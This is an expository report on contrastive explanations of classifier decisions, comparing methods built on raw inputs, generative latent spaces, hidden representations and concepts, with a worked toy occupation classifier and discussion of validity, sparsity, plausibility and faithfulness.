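# Contrastive explanations of classifier decisions: raw inputs or latent features, and what each costs in faithfulness

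## What a contrastive explanation is, and which features it can be built from

A contrastive explanation of a classifier's decision states why the classifier put an input in one class rather than another. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs by the animal they show, loan applications by whether the applicant will probably repay, or biographies by occupation. Many classifiers are neural networks, which store what they learn from examples in a very large number of parameters that nobody can read directly. Someone who wants to check or contest a decision, or repair the classifier, needs a shorter account of the decision.

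Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute a contrastive explanation, and they build it from different kinds of features. Some methods use pixels or words. Others use the numbers a classifier computes internally, the coordinates of a second network trained to model realistic inputs, or properties a person would recognise, such as "striped". The choice of features affects how accurately an explanation describes the classifier and whether it still concerns the original input.

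### Fact and foil

The contrastive view of explanation comes from philosophy. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Peter Lipton defended the idea that to explain an event is to give its cause. But any event has many causes, and most of them would not satisfy anyone as an explanation. Lipton narrowed them down by noticing that why-questions often have the form "why P rather than Q?". He called the event that happened (P) the fact and the alternative that did not happen (Q) the foil.

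The choice of foil affects which cause explains the fact. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton proposes the difference model, in which a good explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If a sprinter took steroids, that explains why he beat a rival who had not taken any, but not why he beat one who had.

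Lipton conceded that the model works well only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two sprinters. Often there is only one. An investigator would ideally compare it with the same case in a world where things had turned out differently, but nobody can observe that world. Classifiers are an exception, because anyone with access to the program can change the input and run it again.

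Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to computer scientists through a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that people ask contrastive questions even when they don't state the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was to leave the door shut, but a poor one if the alternative was to turn on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that equally well. Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, since only the differences matter. In Miller's example, a program that identifies arthropods can explain why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle by mentioning only the eight legs, whereas a full account of "spider" would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

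*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing in text, using the biography of a man with 25 years of experience, an affiliation with a medical centre, and specialties that include oral and maxillofacial surgery. A classifier predicts that his occupation is "dentist". Almost any medical detail in the text can explain why it predicted "dentist" rather than "accountant". A surgeon would also have the medical centre and the surgery, so the explanation for "dentist" rather than "surgeon" has to depend mostly on the word "oral".

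Users often don't say which foil they have in mind, so the explanation method has to choose one. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing methods commonly pick the closest alternative outcome that would change the decision. This foil is convenient to compute, but it may not be the alternative that puzzled the user.

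### Scored features and changed inputs

Two forms of answer are common. One is a list of features with scores. Jacovi and colleagues, for instance, score a word by blanking it out, running the classifier again, and measuring the drop in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. The other is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to the foil, such as an edited biography for which it predicts "surgeon".

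Miller uses "counterfactual" only for the hypothetical absence of a cause, and "foil" for the hypothetical outcome. In machine learning, a counterfactual is usually the altered input, and the foil is the class the model assigns to that input. When there are only two classes, such as loan granted and loan refused, contrastive and counterfactual explanations are harder to tell apart because the decision has only one alternative. With the 27 occupations in the biography data, each prediction has 26 possible foils, which can require different explanations.

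A non-contrastive method measures how much each word raises the classifier's score for "dentist", while a contrastive method measures how much each word raises that score relative to the score for "surgeon". Either method can be applied to words, internal coordinates or concepts, so the choice of method is independent of the choice of features. The two choices are easy to confuse because papers often change both at once, which also makes it hard to know which change produced a better explanation.

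### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Jacovi and colleagues describe a neural classifier as two parts in sequence. An encoder, which may have any number of layers, turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers $h$. A final linear layer then holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the score of that class is the dot product $w_k \cdot h$: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. (A standard function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order.) Because this last step is linear, the gap between two classes is simply

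$$(w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}) \cdot h,$$

and the weights of all the other classes play no part in it.

In a toy version with four words and three occupations, the encoder adds the vectors of the words in the text, regardless of their order.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word: clinic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word: oral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Word: surgery | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
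| Word: audit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Class weights: dentist | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Class weights: surgeon | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Class weights: accountant | −1 | 0 | 2 |

For the text "clinic oral surgery" the hidden vector is $h = (1.5, 1, 0)$. The dentist's score is $2 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 1 = 5$, the surgeon's is $2 \times 1.5 - 1 = 2$, and the accountant's is $-1.5$. The classifier predicts "dentist", by a margin of 3 over surgeon and 6.5 over accountant. One could read the coordinates as roughly medical, dental and financial. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which seldom match such clear concepts, and their encoders do far more than add.

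### Four places to look for features

The most obvious features are the ones the classifier receives, which make up the raw input space. In an image these are pixels, and an explanation might be a heat map over a handwritten digit or a copy of the digit with some pixels altered. In the biography they are words, which an explanation can highlight, delete or replace. For a loan application they would be table columns such as income and debt.

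The hidden representation is the vector $h$ that the classifier itself computes just before its final linear layer. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, $h$ consists of the activations of the last hidden layer, and an explanation could identify the direction in $h$ that separates nines from sevens. For the biography, $h$ is the encoder's vector for the whole text. Jacovi and colleagues build their explanations from $h$, keeping only the part that distinguishes fact from foil.

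A generative latent space belongs to a different network, typically an autoencoder, which learns to compress inputs into a short list of coordinates and rebuild the inputs from them. The half that compresses is also called an encoder, but it plays no part in the classifier's decision. A small step in the coordinates of a digit model might change the slant of a nine or open its loop. In a similar model trained on biographies, a step would produce a slightly different biography. Both this space and the hidden representation are called "latent", which causes confusion, but only the hidden representation holds what the classifier computes about an input.

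Concepts are properties that people have names for, such as the number of legs in Miller's spider image or the gender of the person described in the biographies. Before a method can use a concept, it has to be tied to something measurable, usually a direction in a representation that researchers find from labelled examples. Jacovi and colleagues remove the linearly readable traces of gender from $h$ and observe how the preference for one occupation over another changes. Concepts therefore depend partly on the hidden representation, because their vectors come from the classifier.

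### Searching for a counterfactual

Much of the work on counterfactuals descends from a 2017 proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who looked for the nearest input that would receive the desired prediction. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, showed that several later methods fit one general scheme. With slightly different letters, it reads

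$$\min_{z} \; \text{loss}\big(M(g(z)),\, y_{\text{foil}}\big) + \lambda \, \text{cost}\big(g(z)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the classifier, $z$ is what the search changes, and $g$ maps $z$ to an input for the classifier. The loss shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the foil. The cost is usually the distance from the original input, weighted by $\lambda$. Gradient descent can solve this problem. It starts from the original case and repeatedly makes the small change in $z$ that lowers the total most quickly, until the prediction flips.

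The map $g$ determines which features the search changes. If $g$ is the identity, $z$ is the input itself, and the search changes pixels or table columns directly, as in the 2017 method. If $g$ is the decoder of an autoencoder (the half that rebuilds inputs), the search changes generative latent coordinates, and every candidate is an output of the decoder. REVISE works this way.

The hidden representation $h$ fits the scheme less well. It is easy to change $h$ until the classifier predicts the foil, because the final layer's output depends only on $h$, but an ordinary classifier has no map from $h$ back to an input.

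Methods also differ in where they measure distance. The formula above measures it between the original input and the finished one. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) measures it between latent coordinates instead, on the grounds that there is no good measure of the distance between, say, two occupations. The method encodes the applicant's data, samples points in a thin shell around the result, decodes each one and passes it to the classifier. If no prediction changes, the shell moves outward. The method returns the closest counterfactual it found in latent space, but another may be closer in the original units, such as dollars or years.

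A small experiment by Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, shows how much the choice of $g$ matters. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits, took an image it correctly classified as a nine, and searched for a counterfactual it would classify as a seven. The search over raw pixels returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original nine, while REVISE returned one that looked much more like a real seven. The network classified both as sevens with very high probability.

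### What makes a counterfactual good

Both of those sevens are valid, meaning that the classifier assigns each counterfactual to the foil. Any method must achieve at least this. Definitions of validity vary. The formal condition in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is only that the predicted class should change. With two classes, the definitions are equivalent, but with 27, a search for a counterfactual classified as "surgeon" could stop at one classified as "accountant".

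An explanation is sparse if it names or changes few features. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures sparsity by counting the input features that differ between the original and the counterfactual, so, confusingly, a low "sparsity" is better. The count depends on the space in which the features are counted. Suppose the foil in the toy example is "accountant" and the only permitted edit is to replace words with "audit". Replacing one word is never enough, but replacing any two is, so the sparsest counterfactual changes two of the three features. In the hidden representation, it changes only one, because raising the third coordinate from 0 to any value above 3.25 is enough. Likewise, one step along one latent coordinate of a digit model can alter hundreds of pixels. Claims that one method gives sparser explanations than another therefore mean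 little when the methods use different spaces.

Plausibility is resemblance to real data of the foil class. Altmeyer and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as one that could have come from $p(x \mid y_{\text{foil}})$, the true distribution of inputs in that class. Nobody has access to that distribution, so researchers substitute something they can compute, such as the average distance to known examples of the class. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets, measures how probable each counterfactual is under a statistical model fitted to data labelled with the classifier's own predictions. A counterfactual therefore scores well if it resembles the inputs the classifier places in the foil class, which is different from resembling the class's real members wherever the classifier is often wrong. Furman and colleagues complain that studies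 define their metrics differently, which makes rankings of methods unstable.

Faithfulness is the most troublesome term, and it helps to split it in two. The first part, faithfulness to the model, is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier computes or has learned. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe it in terms of the model's true reasoning process and contrast it with "plausibility", which is how convincing an explanation is to people. (This is a second sense of "plausibility", unrelated to resembling the data.) They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that does not describe how the model reached that prediction. They also expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, and recommend treating faithfulness as a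 matter of degree.

Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness for counterfactuals by replacing the true distribution in their definition of plausibility with $p_\theta(x \mid y_{\text{foil}})$, the distribution of inputs that the classifier's parameters $\theta$ imply for the foil class, and they built a metric on it. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) later describes plausible counterfactuals as consistent with the data and faithful ones as consistent with what the model has learned about the data. This sense of faithfulness is narrow, because a counterfactual can match what a classifier has learned about sevens in general and still reveal little about how the classifier processed one particular nine.

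An explanation is faithful to the input to the extent that it concerns this particular input and can be expressed as a change to it. Given an image of a nine, a latent search might return a realistic seven in different handwriting, and the person who asked would have trouble telling which differences mattered. An edit to $h$ that no actual text could produce can't be expressed as a change to the biography.

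Pawelczyk and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense. They require that a counterfactual not be an outlier relative to correctly classified examples of the desired class, and that a chain of short steps connect it to such examples without the prediction changing along the way. These tests involve the classifier, but they mainly measure closeness to the data, which this report calls plausibility. For Altmeyer and colleagues, closeness to the data counts as faithful only to the extent that the classifier has learned what the data look like. The same two methods can therefore rank in opposite orders under the two definitions. Using an autoencoder helps a counterfactual pass the tests of Pawelczyk and colleagues almost by design, but Altmeyer and colleagues regard it as a possible source of interference, because the explanation then depends on a second model as well as on the classifier.

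## The case for computing over raw inputs

A classifier is a function of its inputs, so anyone who can run it can test an explanation stated in those inputs. If the explanation is that a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have succeeded with £45,000, a sceptic can enter the higher figure and see whether the decision changes. The test requires neither a theory of what the network's internal coordinates mean nor a second network, whose errors could affect the explanation.

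The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which discusses what companies should tell people about automated decisions under EU data protection law. They want an explanation to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires describing the classifier's internal logic. Explanations in terms of input features also help people check their files for mistakes. A clerk can mistype an income without changing the age or occupation recorded next to it, however strongly the three are correlated in the population. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for treating the features as independent.

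### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Their search, introduced in the previous section, changes the input directly. For a trained classifier $f$, an original input $x$ and a desired output $y'$, it looks for the $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $\lambda$ weights the loss instead of the distance $d$, but the idea is the same. The search starts from random values, lowers the total by gradient descent, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several, because the nearest one may involve changing something the person cannot change.

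They measure distance as

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a value of feature $k$ and that feature's median. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes, as opposed to squared ones, favours answers that alter a few features and leave the rest alone.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues used a small network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For one Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted a grade well below the mean. They searched for changes to the inputs that would make it predict a mean grade. With plain squared distance, the search raised the grade-point average to 5.3 and the exam score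 to 28.9, and changed the race to white. With the weighted distance, it left the grade-point average at 3.3, raised the exam score to 33.5 and again changed the race.

The student can't act on the second answer but could use it to contest the prediction, because it shows that the network's output for this student depends on race. A counterfactual reveals only one dependency, though, so one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although they came from the same network.

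In practice, the search can also fail or change more features than necessary. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran it on 3,755 predictions by small classifiers trained on 21 tabular datasets. The search found no valid counterfactual for about 8% of the predictions by tree-based classifiers and 11% of those by neural networks. The counterfactuals it did find changed about 20 features on average, out of an average of 27, although changing two was usually enough. Gradient descent probably left small, unnecessary differences in many features.

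An input can also have several nearest counterfactuals, in which case the algorithm chooses which one a user sees. For the tree-based classifiers, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features, counting feature values as the same if the trees treat them alike. The lists completed within five minutes had a median of 19 counterfactuals and a maximum of 17,697.

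Wachter and colleagues wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images. The search that finds counterfactuals also produces adversarial examples, whose changes people can barely see.

### What is present and what is missing

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by what they did not find. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to motivate its Contrastive Explanations Method, which produces two sets of features. The pertinent positives are a minimal part of the input that is sufficient for the predicted class, and the pertinent negatives are a minimal set of absent features that would change the class if added.

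To find the pertinent negatives of an input $x_0$ with predicted class $t$, the method looks for an addition $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot \max\Big\{ s_t(x_0 + \delta) - \max_{i \neq t} s_i(x_0 + \delta),\; -\kappa \Big\} + \beta \|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Here $s_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$. The expression in braces decreases as another class's score approaches and then exceeds that of class $t$. It stops decreasing once the lead reaches $\kappa$, so a larger lead brings no further benefit in the search. The last two terms keep the addition small and confined to few features, and $c$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms.

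For pertinent positives, $\delta$ may contain only what is already in the input. The classifier takes $\delta$ alone as input, and the two scores in the loss swap places, so minimizing the loss favors the original class. The method allows only additions for pertinent negatives and only deletions for pertinent positives, whereas an ordinary search for adversarial examples can add and delete at once.

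In the main example, the input is a handwritten 3 in white on black. Black pixels have the value zero, which the method treats as absence. The method finds a set of white pixels that are enough for the classifier to predict 3, and a short missing stroke across the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. The explanation is therefore that the digit is a 3 because certain pixels are lit and others are dark. The two heat-map methods in the comparison did not mark the missing stroke.

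The toy classifier from the previous section has a one-word pertinent positive, "oral", which alone gives scores of 2 for dentist, −1 for surgeon and 0 for accountant. Pertinent negatives are harder to find, because adding "audit" once raises the accountant's score only to 0.5, compared with 5 for the dentist. It takes four copies of the word to change the prediction.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested their explanations by running the classifiers again. On all three of their datasets, every set of pertinent positives kept the original class and every set of pertinent negatives changed it. Raw inputs make this kind of check possible, though it confirms only that the sets meet the search's requirements.

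They also asked experts about 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk of fraud. The experts accepted the pertinent positives for 90.3% of the invoices and the pertinent negatives for 94.7%. For the two heat-map methods, whose positively scored features were treated as pertinent positives, they accepted 86.6% and 88.2%. These differences are small for a sample of 45 invoices. The experts were also judging whether the reasons made sense to them, and a network can rely on something else even when they do.

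The third dataset, brain scans of people with and without autism in almost equal numbers, shows the danger. The classifier was right only about 61% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the explanations' agreement with earlier findings about autism as evidence for their method. But a classifier this weak may have learned little about autism, so the agreement is poor evidence that the explanations describe the classifier.

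Two features of the method limit the case for it. The inner maximum runs over all the other classes, so the method picks the foil rather than the user. For one medium-risk invoice, it explained why the risk was not high, which would not help someone who wanted to know why it was not low. Replacing the maximum with the score of a chosen foil would solve this. The method also has an optional term that penalises images an autoencoder cannot reconstruct well. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that this term made the strokes thicker and easier to read, but it adds a second model, which computing over raw inputs is meant to avoid.

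### Attributing the difference between two scores

The methods so far change the input until the class changes. Another approach leaves the decision unchanged and divides the classifier's preference for fact over foil among the features. Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this approach to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. A language model is a classifier whose classes are all the words that could come next, so asking why it predicted "has" instead of "have" is an ordinary contrastive question.

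A network represents each input word $i$ by a vector $x_i$. Write $m(x)$ for the model's output for the fact minus its output for the foil. Yin and Neubig's gradient method scores the word as

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} m(x),$$

and their erasure method scores it as

$$m(x) - m(x_{\neg i}),$$

where $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with the word's vector set to zero. Erasure directly measures what happens when the word disappears. The gradient only estimates this, by treating the network as if it were linear, but one pass forward and one pass back through the network are enough to score every word. Erasure needs a separate run for each word, or 300 extra runs for a biography of 300 words.

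The toy classifier really is linear, so the two methods agree. "Clinic" has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and adds 2 to the dentist's score, 2 to the surgeon's and −1 to the accountant's. Its contribution to dentist over surgeon is therefore $2 - 2 = 0$, and to dentist over accountant $2 - (-1) = 3$. The same subtraction for the other words gives:

| Word | Dentist alone | Dentist over surgeon | Dentist over accountant |
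|---|---|---|---|
| clinic | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| oral | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| surgery | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |

Each column adds up to the score or margin it explains. "Clinic" and "oral" contribute equally to the dentist score. "Oral" accounts for the whole preference for dentist over surgeon, while "clinic" contributes most to the preference for dentist over accountant. The same three words are ranked each time, and the ranking changes only because the quantity being explained changes.

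The foil's scores have to be subtracted from the fact's before either set is rescaled. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) describes a contrastive version of KernelSHAP, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction. The contrastive version divides the fact's word scores by their length as a vector, does the same for the foil's, and then subtracts. On the toy scores, this would give "clinic" about −0.15 for dentist over surgeon, although the word helps both classes equally, and the results would no longer add up to the margin of 3.

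In a real network, scoring words one at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If either of two words is enough to keep the prediction at "dentist", erasing only one may barely change the output, leaving both with low scores. Detecting this redundancy requires looking at sets of features.

### Minimal sets with a guarantee

Formal explanation methods work with such sets and prove what they assert. Let $v$ be the input and $c$ the class that the classifier $M$ predicts for it. A contrastive set $Y$ is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction while everything else stays fixed:

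$$\text{for some } x: \quad x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \notin Y, \text{ and } M(x) \neq c.$$

A sufficient set $X$ is one that fixes the prediction whatever happens to the other features:

$$\text{for every } x: \quad \text{if } x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X, \text{ then } M(x) = c.$$

Both must be minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped. This condition is weaker than requiring the smallest possible set, since a different set may have fewer features.

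An example in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) shows how contrastive sets and sufficient sets are related. A simple program accepts some strings of letters and rejects others, including "accc". It would accept "bccc", so the first letter forms a contrastive set. It would also accept "abcd", so the second and fourth letters form another. One minimal sufficient set contains the first and second letters, and the other contains the first and fourth. Each of these sufficient sets includes one letter from every contrastive set.

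This holds in general. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, one could change the prediction by changing only the contrastive set's features, even though holding the sufficient set fixed guarantees the prediction. The relation also holds in reverse, so the complete collection of either kind of set determines the other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, as a result, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. The answers to "why this class?" and "why not another?" therefore involve the same features overall, provided that any other class can serve as the foil.

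Cuartas Granada and colleagues also score each feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. For "accc", the first letter scores 1, the second and fourth each score ½, and the third scores 0.

A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features would change the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues strengthen it by adding the features that must stay as they are. Their example has three on/off features, restated here as a lending rule. The lender approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and savings. An applicant has a job but neither of the other two. Savings and a guarantor are each a contrastive set. The stronger explanations also show what each change depends on. Savings would secure the loan as long as the applicant keeps the job, with or without a guarantor, and a guarantor would secure it regardless of the job or savings.

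To compute such an explanation, the algorithm starts with every feature free to change. It then fixes the features one by one at their original values, and each time a solver checks whether changing the free features could still change the prediction. If so, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, it belongs to the contrastive set. A second pass checks which of the fixed features must stay fixed. The number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of features, but each call has to cover every possible input.

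The method finished on all 3,755 predictions mentioned above, taking about 2 seconds on average for the tree-based classifiers and 0.3 seconds for the neural networks. It changed two features on average and usually just one. DiCE, a popular search method without guarantees, changed nearly as few, averaging 2.3 for the trees and 2.1 for the networks. The main advantage over DiCE is therefore the guarantee, but for neural networks it held only while about 21 other features kept their values, in datasets that averaged 27 features. The networks were also tiny, with at most 1,121 parameters.

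Larger networks are the main difficulty. According to De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, proving that a network's prediction survives a set of changes can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, and an explanation requires many such proofs. They report that exact minimal explanations are hard to obtain beyond networks with tens of non-linear units, or inputs with few features. (The duality does not remove the cost. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, from 2023, notes that finding the smallest set that meets every contrastive set is itself a computationally hard problem, although modern solvers often manage it.)

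Recent methods handle larger networks by giving weaker guarantees. De Palma and colleagues sort the pixels into three groups: those the prover can show to be irrelevant, those for which it finds a change that flips the prediction, and those it cannot resolve within the time limit. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 non-linear units, the standard explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels in the second group covered a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes sufficient sets for medium-sized and large networks and estimates how far each set is, at most, from a minimal one.

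Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user choose the foil. In their example, a classifier correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest alternative is "no passing", but the dangerous one is "60 kph". The method ranks pixels by how strongly they affect the preference for "stop" over "60 kph". It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can change by up to a fixed amount, in any direction, while provably never making "60 kph" score higher than "stop". The resulting explanation has the form "even if these pixels changed, the sign would not become 60 kph". This is useful to a safety engineer, but it is not a counterfactual, because it does not identify a change that would alter the decision.

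### Rules for tabular data

*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to answer a question about a named foil with less computation when the data is tabular. The method samples data points around the case and labels them with the classifier's predictions. It then trains a small decision tree to separate the foil from every other class, giving nearby points more weight. In that tree, it finds the leaf that contains the case and the closest leaf that predicts the foil. The explanation consists of the conditions that lead to the foil leaf but not to the case's leaf, for example that a flower's petals would have to be narrower than a certain width.

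Across three small datasets and four types of classifier, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. They are easy to read, but they describe the tree that stands in for the classifier, not the classifier itself. The tree's agreement with the classifier averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and fell to 0.86 in the worst case. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users add their own constraints to explanations from decision trees, such as ruling out a change of age. It too requires a tree that stands in for another classifier to match it closely. This requirement doesn't apply when the classifier is itself a decision tree.

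### Adding and removing pixels

The most serious objection to several of these methods is that they lack a sound definition of an absent feature. In an image of a white digit on a black background, a black pixel plausibly contains nothing. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* that colour photographs have no pixel value that means "nothing". Their objection carries weight because several of them worked on the original Contrastive Explanations Method. That method would count raising a dark object's pixel values as an addition, even when this makes the object fade into a bright background. Dhurandhar and colleagues had proposed treating the most common or the median pixel value as "no signal", but a sky-blue patch on a bird would then count as missing whenever most of the photograph was sky.

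One reply is to work with groups of pixels instead of single ones. Luss and colleagues divide a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and look for the fewest patches that preserve the predicted class. A patch such as an ear or a wheel is easier to interpret than scattered dots. But the explanation then depends on the program that draws the patches and cannot be finer than they are. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' comparison, a superpixel method marked most of each digit as relevant, and they found no sensible way to divide the brain scans into patches. The method also needs something to fill the space where a patch was. Superpixels offer little help with pertinent negatives because an image contains no patches of what is missing, so Luss and colleagues used concepts instead of pixels for those.

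A better reply is available for text, because many language models are trained to predict words hidden by a special mask symbol. In their training data, the mask marks a word as unknown. Replacing "oral" with the mask is therefore a more natural deletion than setting its vector to zero, which may not correspond to any word the model has ever received. The reply is weaker for a classifier that was later trained only on complete texts, because it may have learned to treat the mask as unusual. It also doesn't apply to image classifiers that were trained without masked patches.

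Wachter and colleagues' search and the formal methods avoid the objection because neither needs a value that stands for absence. Both let a pixel take any permitted value, so the permitted inputs include countless images that no camera would produce. The nearest counterfactual may be one of these images, and a sufficient set of pixels has to guarantee the decision even for those that share its pixel values. Even a proven result can be a list of pixels that means little to a person. Partly for this reason, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to concepts instead.

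## The case for computing in the classifier's own hidden layer

The final layer of a neural classifier receives only the hidden vector $h$, not pixels or words, so anything the network has learned about the difference between dentists and surgeons can affect the decision only through $h$. This is the main argument for looking in $h$ for the features that separate two classes. The coordinates of $h$ are features that the classifier has learned, whereas a single pixel means little, and the final layer's weights show exactly how the classifier compares one class with another. Computing an explanation this way requires access to the classifier's internals, which a rejected loan applicant usually lacks.

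### The contrastive direction

As the first section showed, the classifier's preference for fact over foil is $(w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}) \cdot h$. Jacovi and colleagues call the vector in brackets the contrastive direction and write it as $u$, so the preference is $u \cdot h$. If a vector $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, then $v \cdot w_{\text{fact}} = v \cdot w_{\text{foil}}$, so adding $v$ to $h$ changes both scores by the same amount and leaves the preference unchanged.

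One can therefore split $h$ into a multiple of $u$, written $\alpha u$, and a remainder perpendicular to $u$. The remainder is perpendicular only if $u \cdot (h - \alpha u) = 0$, which gives $\alpha = (u \cdot h)/(u \cdot u)$. Jacovi and colleagues discard the remainder and keep

$$C(h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{u \cdot u}\, u.$$

$C(h)$ is the orthogonal projection of $h$ onto $u$, so $u \cdot C(h) = u \cdot h$, and the difference between the two scores is preserved exactly. The scores themselves are not preserved, although a footnote in the paper suggests that they are.

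In the toy classifier, $u$ is $(0, 3, 0)$ for dentist over surgeon and $(3, 2, -2)$ for dentist over accountant. The text is again "clinic oral surgery".

| | Original | Projected for dentist over surgeon | Projected for dentist over accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (1.5, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1.15, 0.76, −0.76) |
| Dentist score | 5 | 2 | 3.82 |
| Surgeon score | 2 | −1 | 1.53 |
| Accountant score | −1.5 | 0 | −2.68 |

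Dentist still scores 3 points higher than surgeon in the second column and 6.5 points higher than accountant in the third, but every individual score has changed. In the second column, accountant now scores higher than surgeon.

The vector $(0, 1, 0)$ is easy to interpret because it is also the hidden vector of the one-word text "oral". No text in the toy vocabulary can produce the other projection, because its third coordinate, which one could read as "financial", is −0.76 and every word adds zero or more there. That coordinate was 0 for the original text, so it contributed nothing to the margin. After the projection, it accounts for $-2 \times -0.76$, or about 1.5 of the 6.5 points.

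The coordinates of a projected vector are therefore a poor guide to what was in the input. For a given fact and foil, every projected vector is a multiple of the same $u$, and only the size of the margin varies between inputs. Two biographies with equal margins have identical projections, even if one mentions oral surgery and the other a degree in dentistry. Finding out which words or concepts produced the margin requires changing them and measuring the effect.

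### Why the projection leaves the ranking unchanged

Jacovi and colleagues measure the effect of such a change by the drop in the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability, which they call $\delta$. Let $p$ be the classifier's probabilities before the change and $q$ its probabilities afterwards. Then

$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}} + q_{\text{foil}}}.$$

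The softmax makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the class's score, and the factor that depends on all the other classes cancels out of each fraction. This leaves

$$\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u \cdot h}} = \sigma(u \cdot h),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $h'$ is the hidden vector after the change, then

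$$\delta = \sigma(u \cdot h) - \sigma(u \cdot h').$$

Jacovi and colleagues mask a word or erase a concept, project the resulting vector onto $u$, and then compute $\delta$. But $u \cdot C(h') = u \cdot h'$, so $\delta$ is the same with or without the projection. The contrast in the rankings comes from comparing two classes, not from the projection. Jacovi and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they observe that the projection preserves contrastive behaviour by construction, which is why they don't use $\delta$ to measure the effect of the projection alone.

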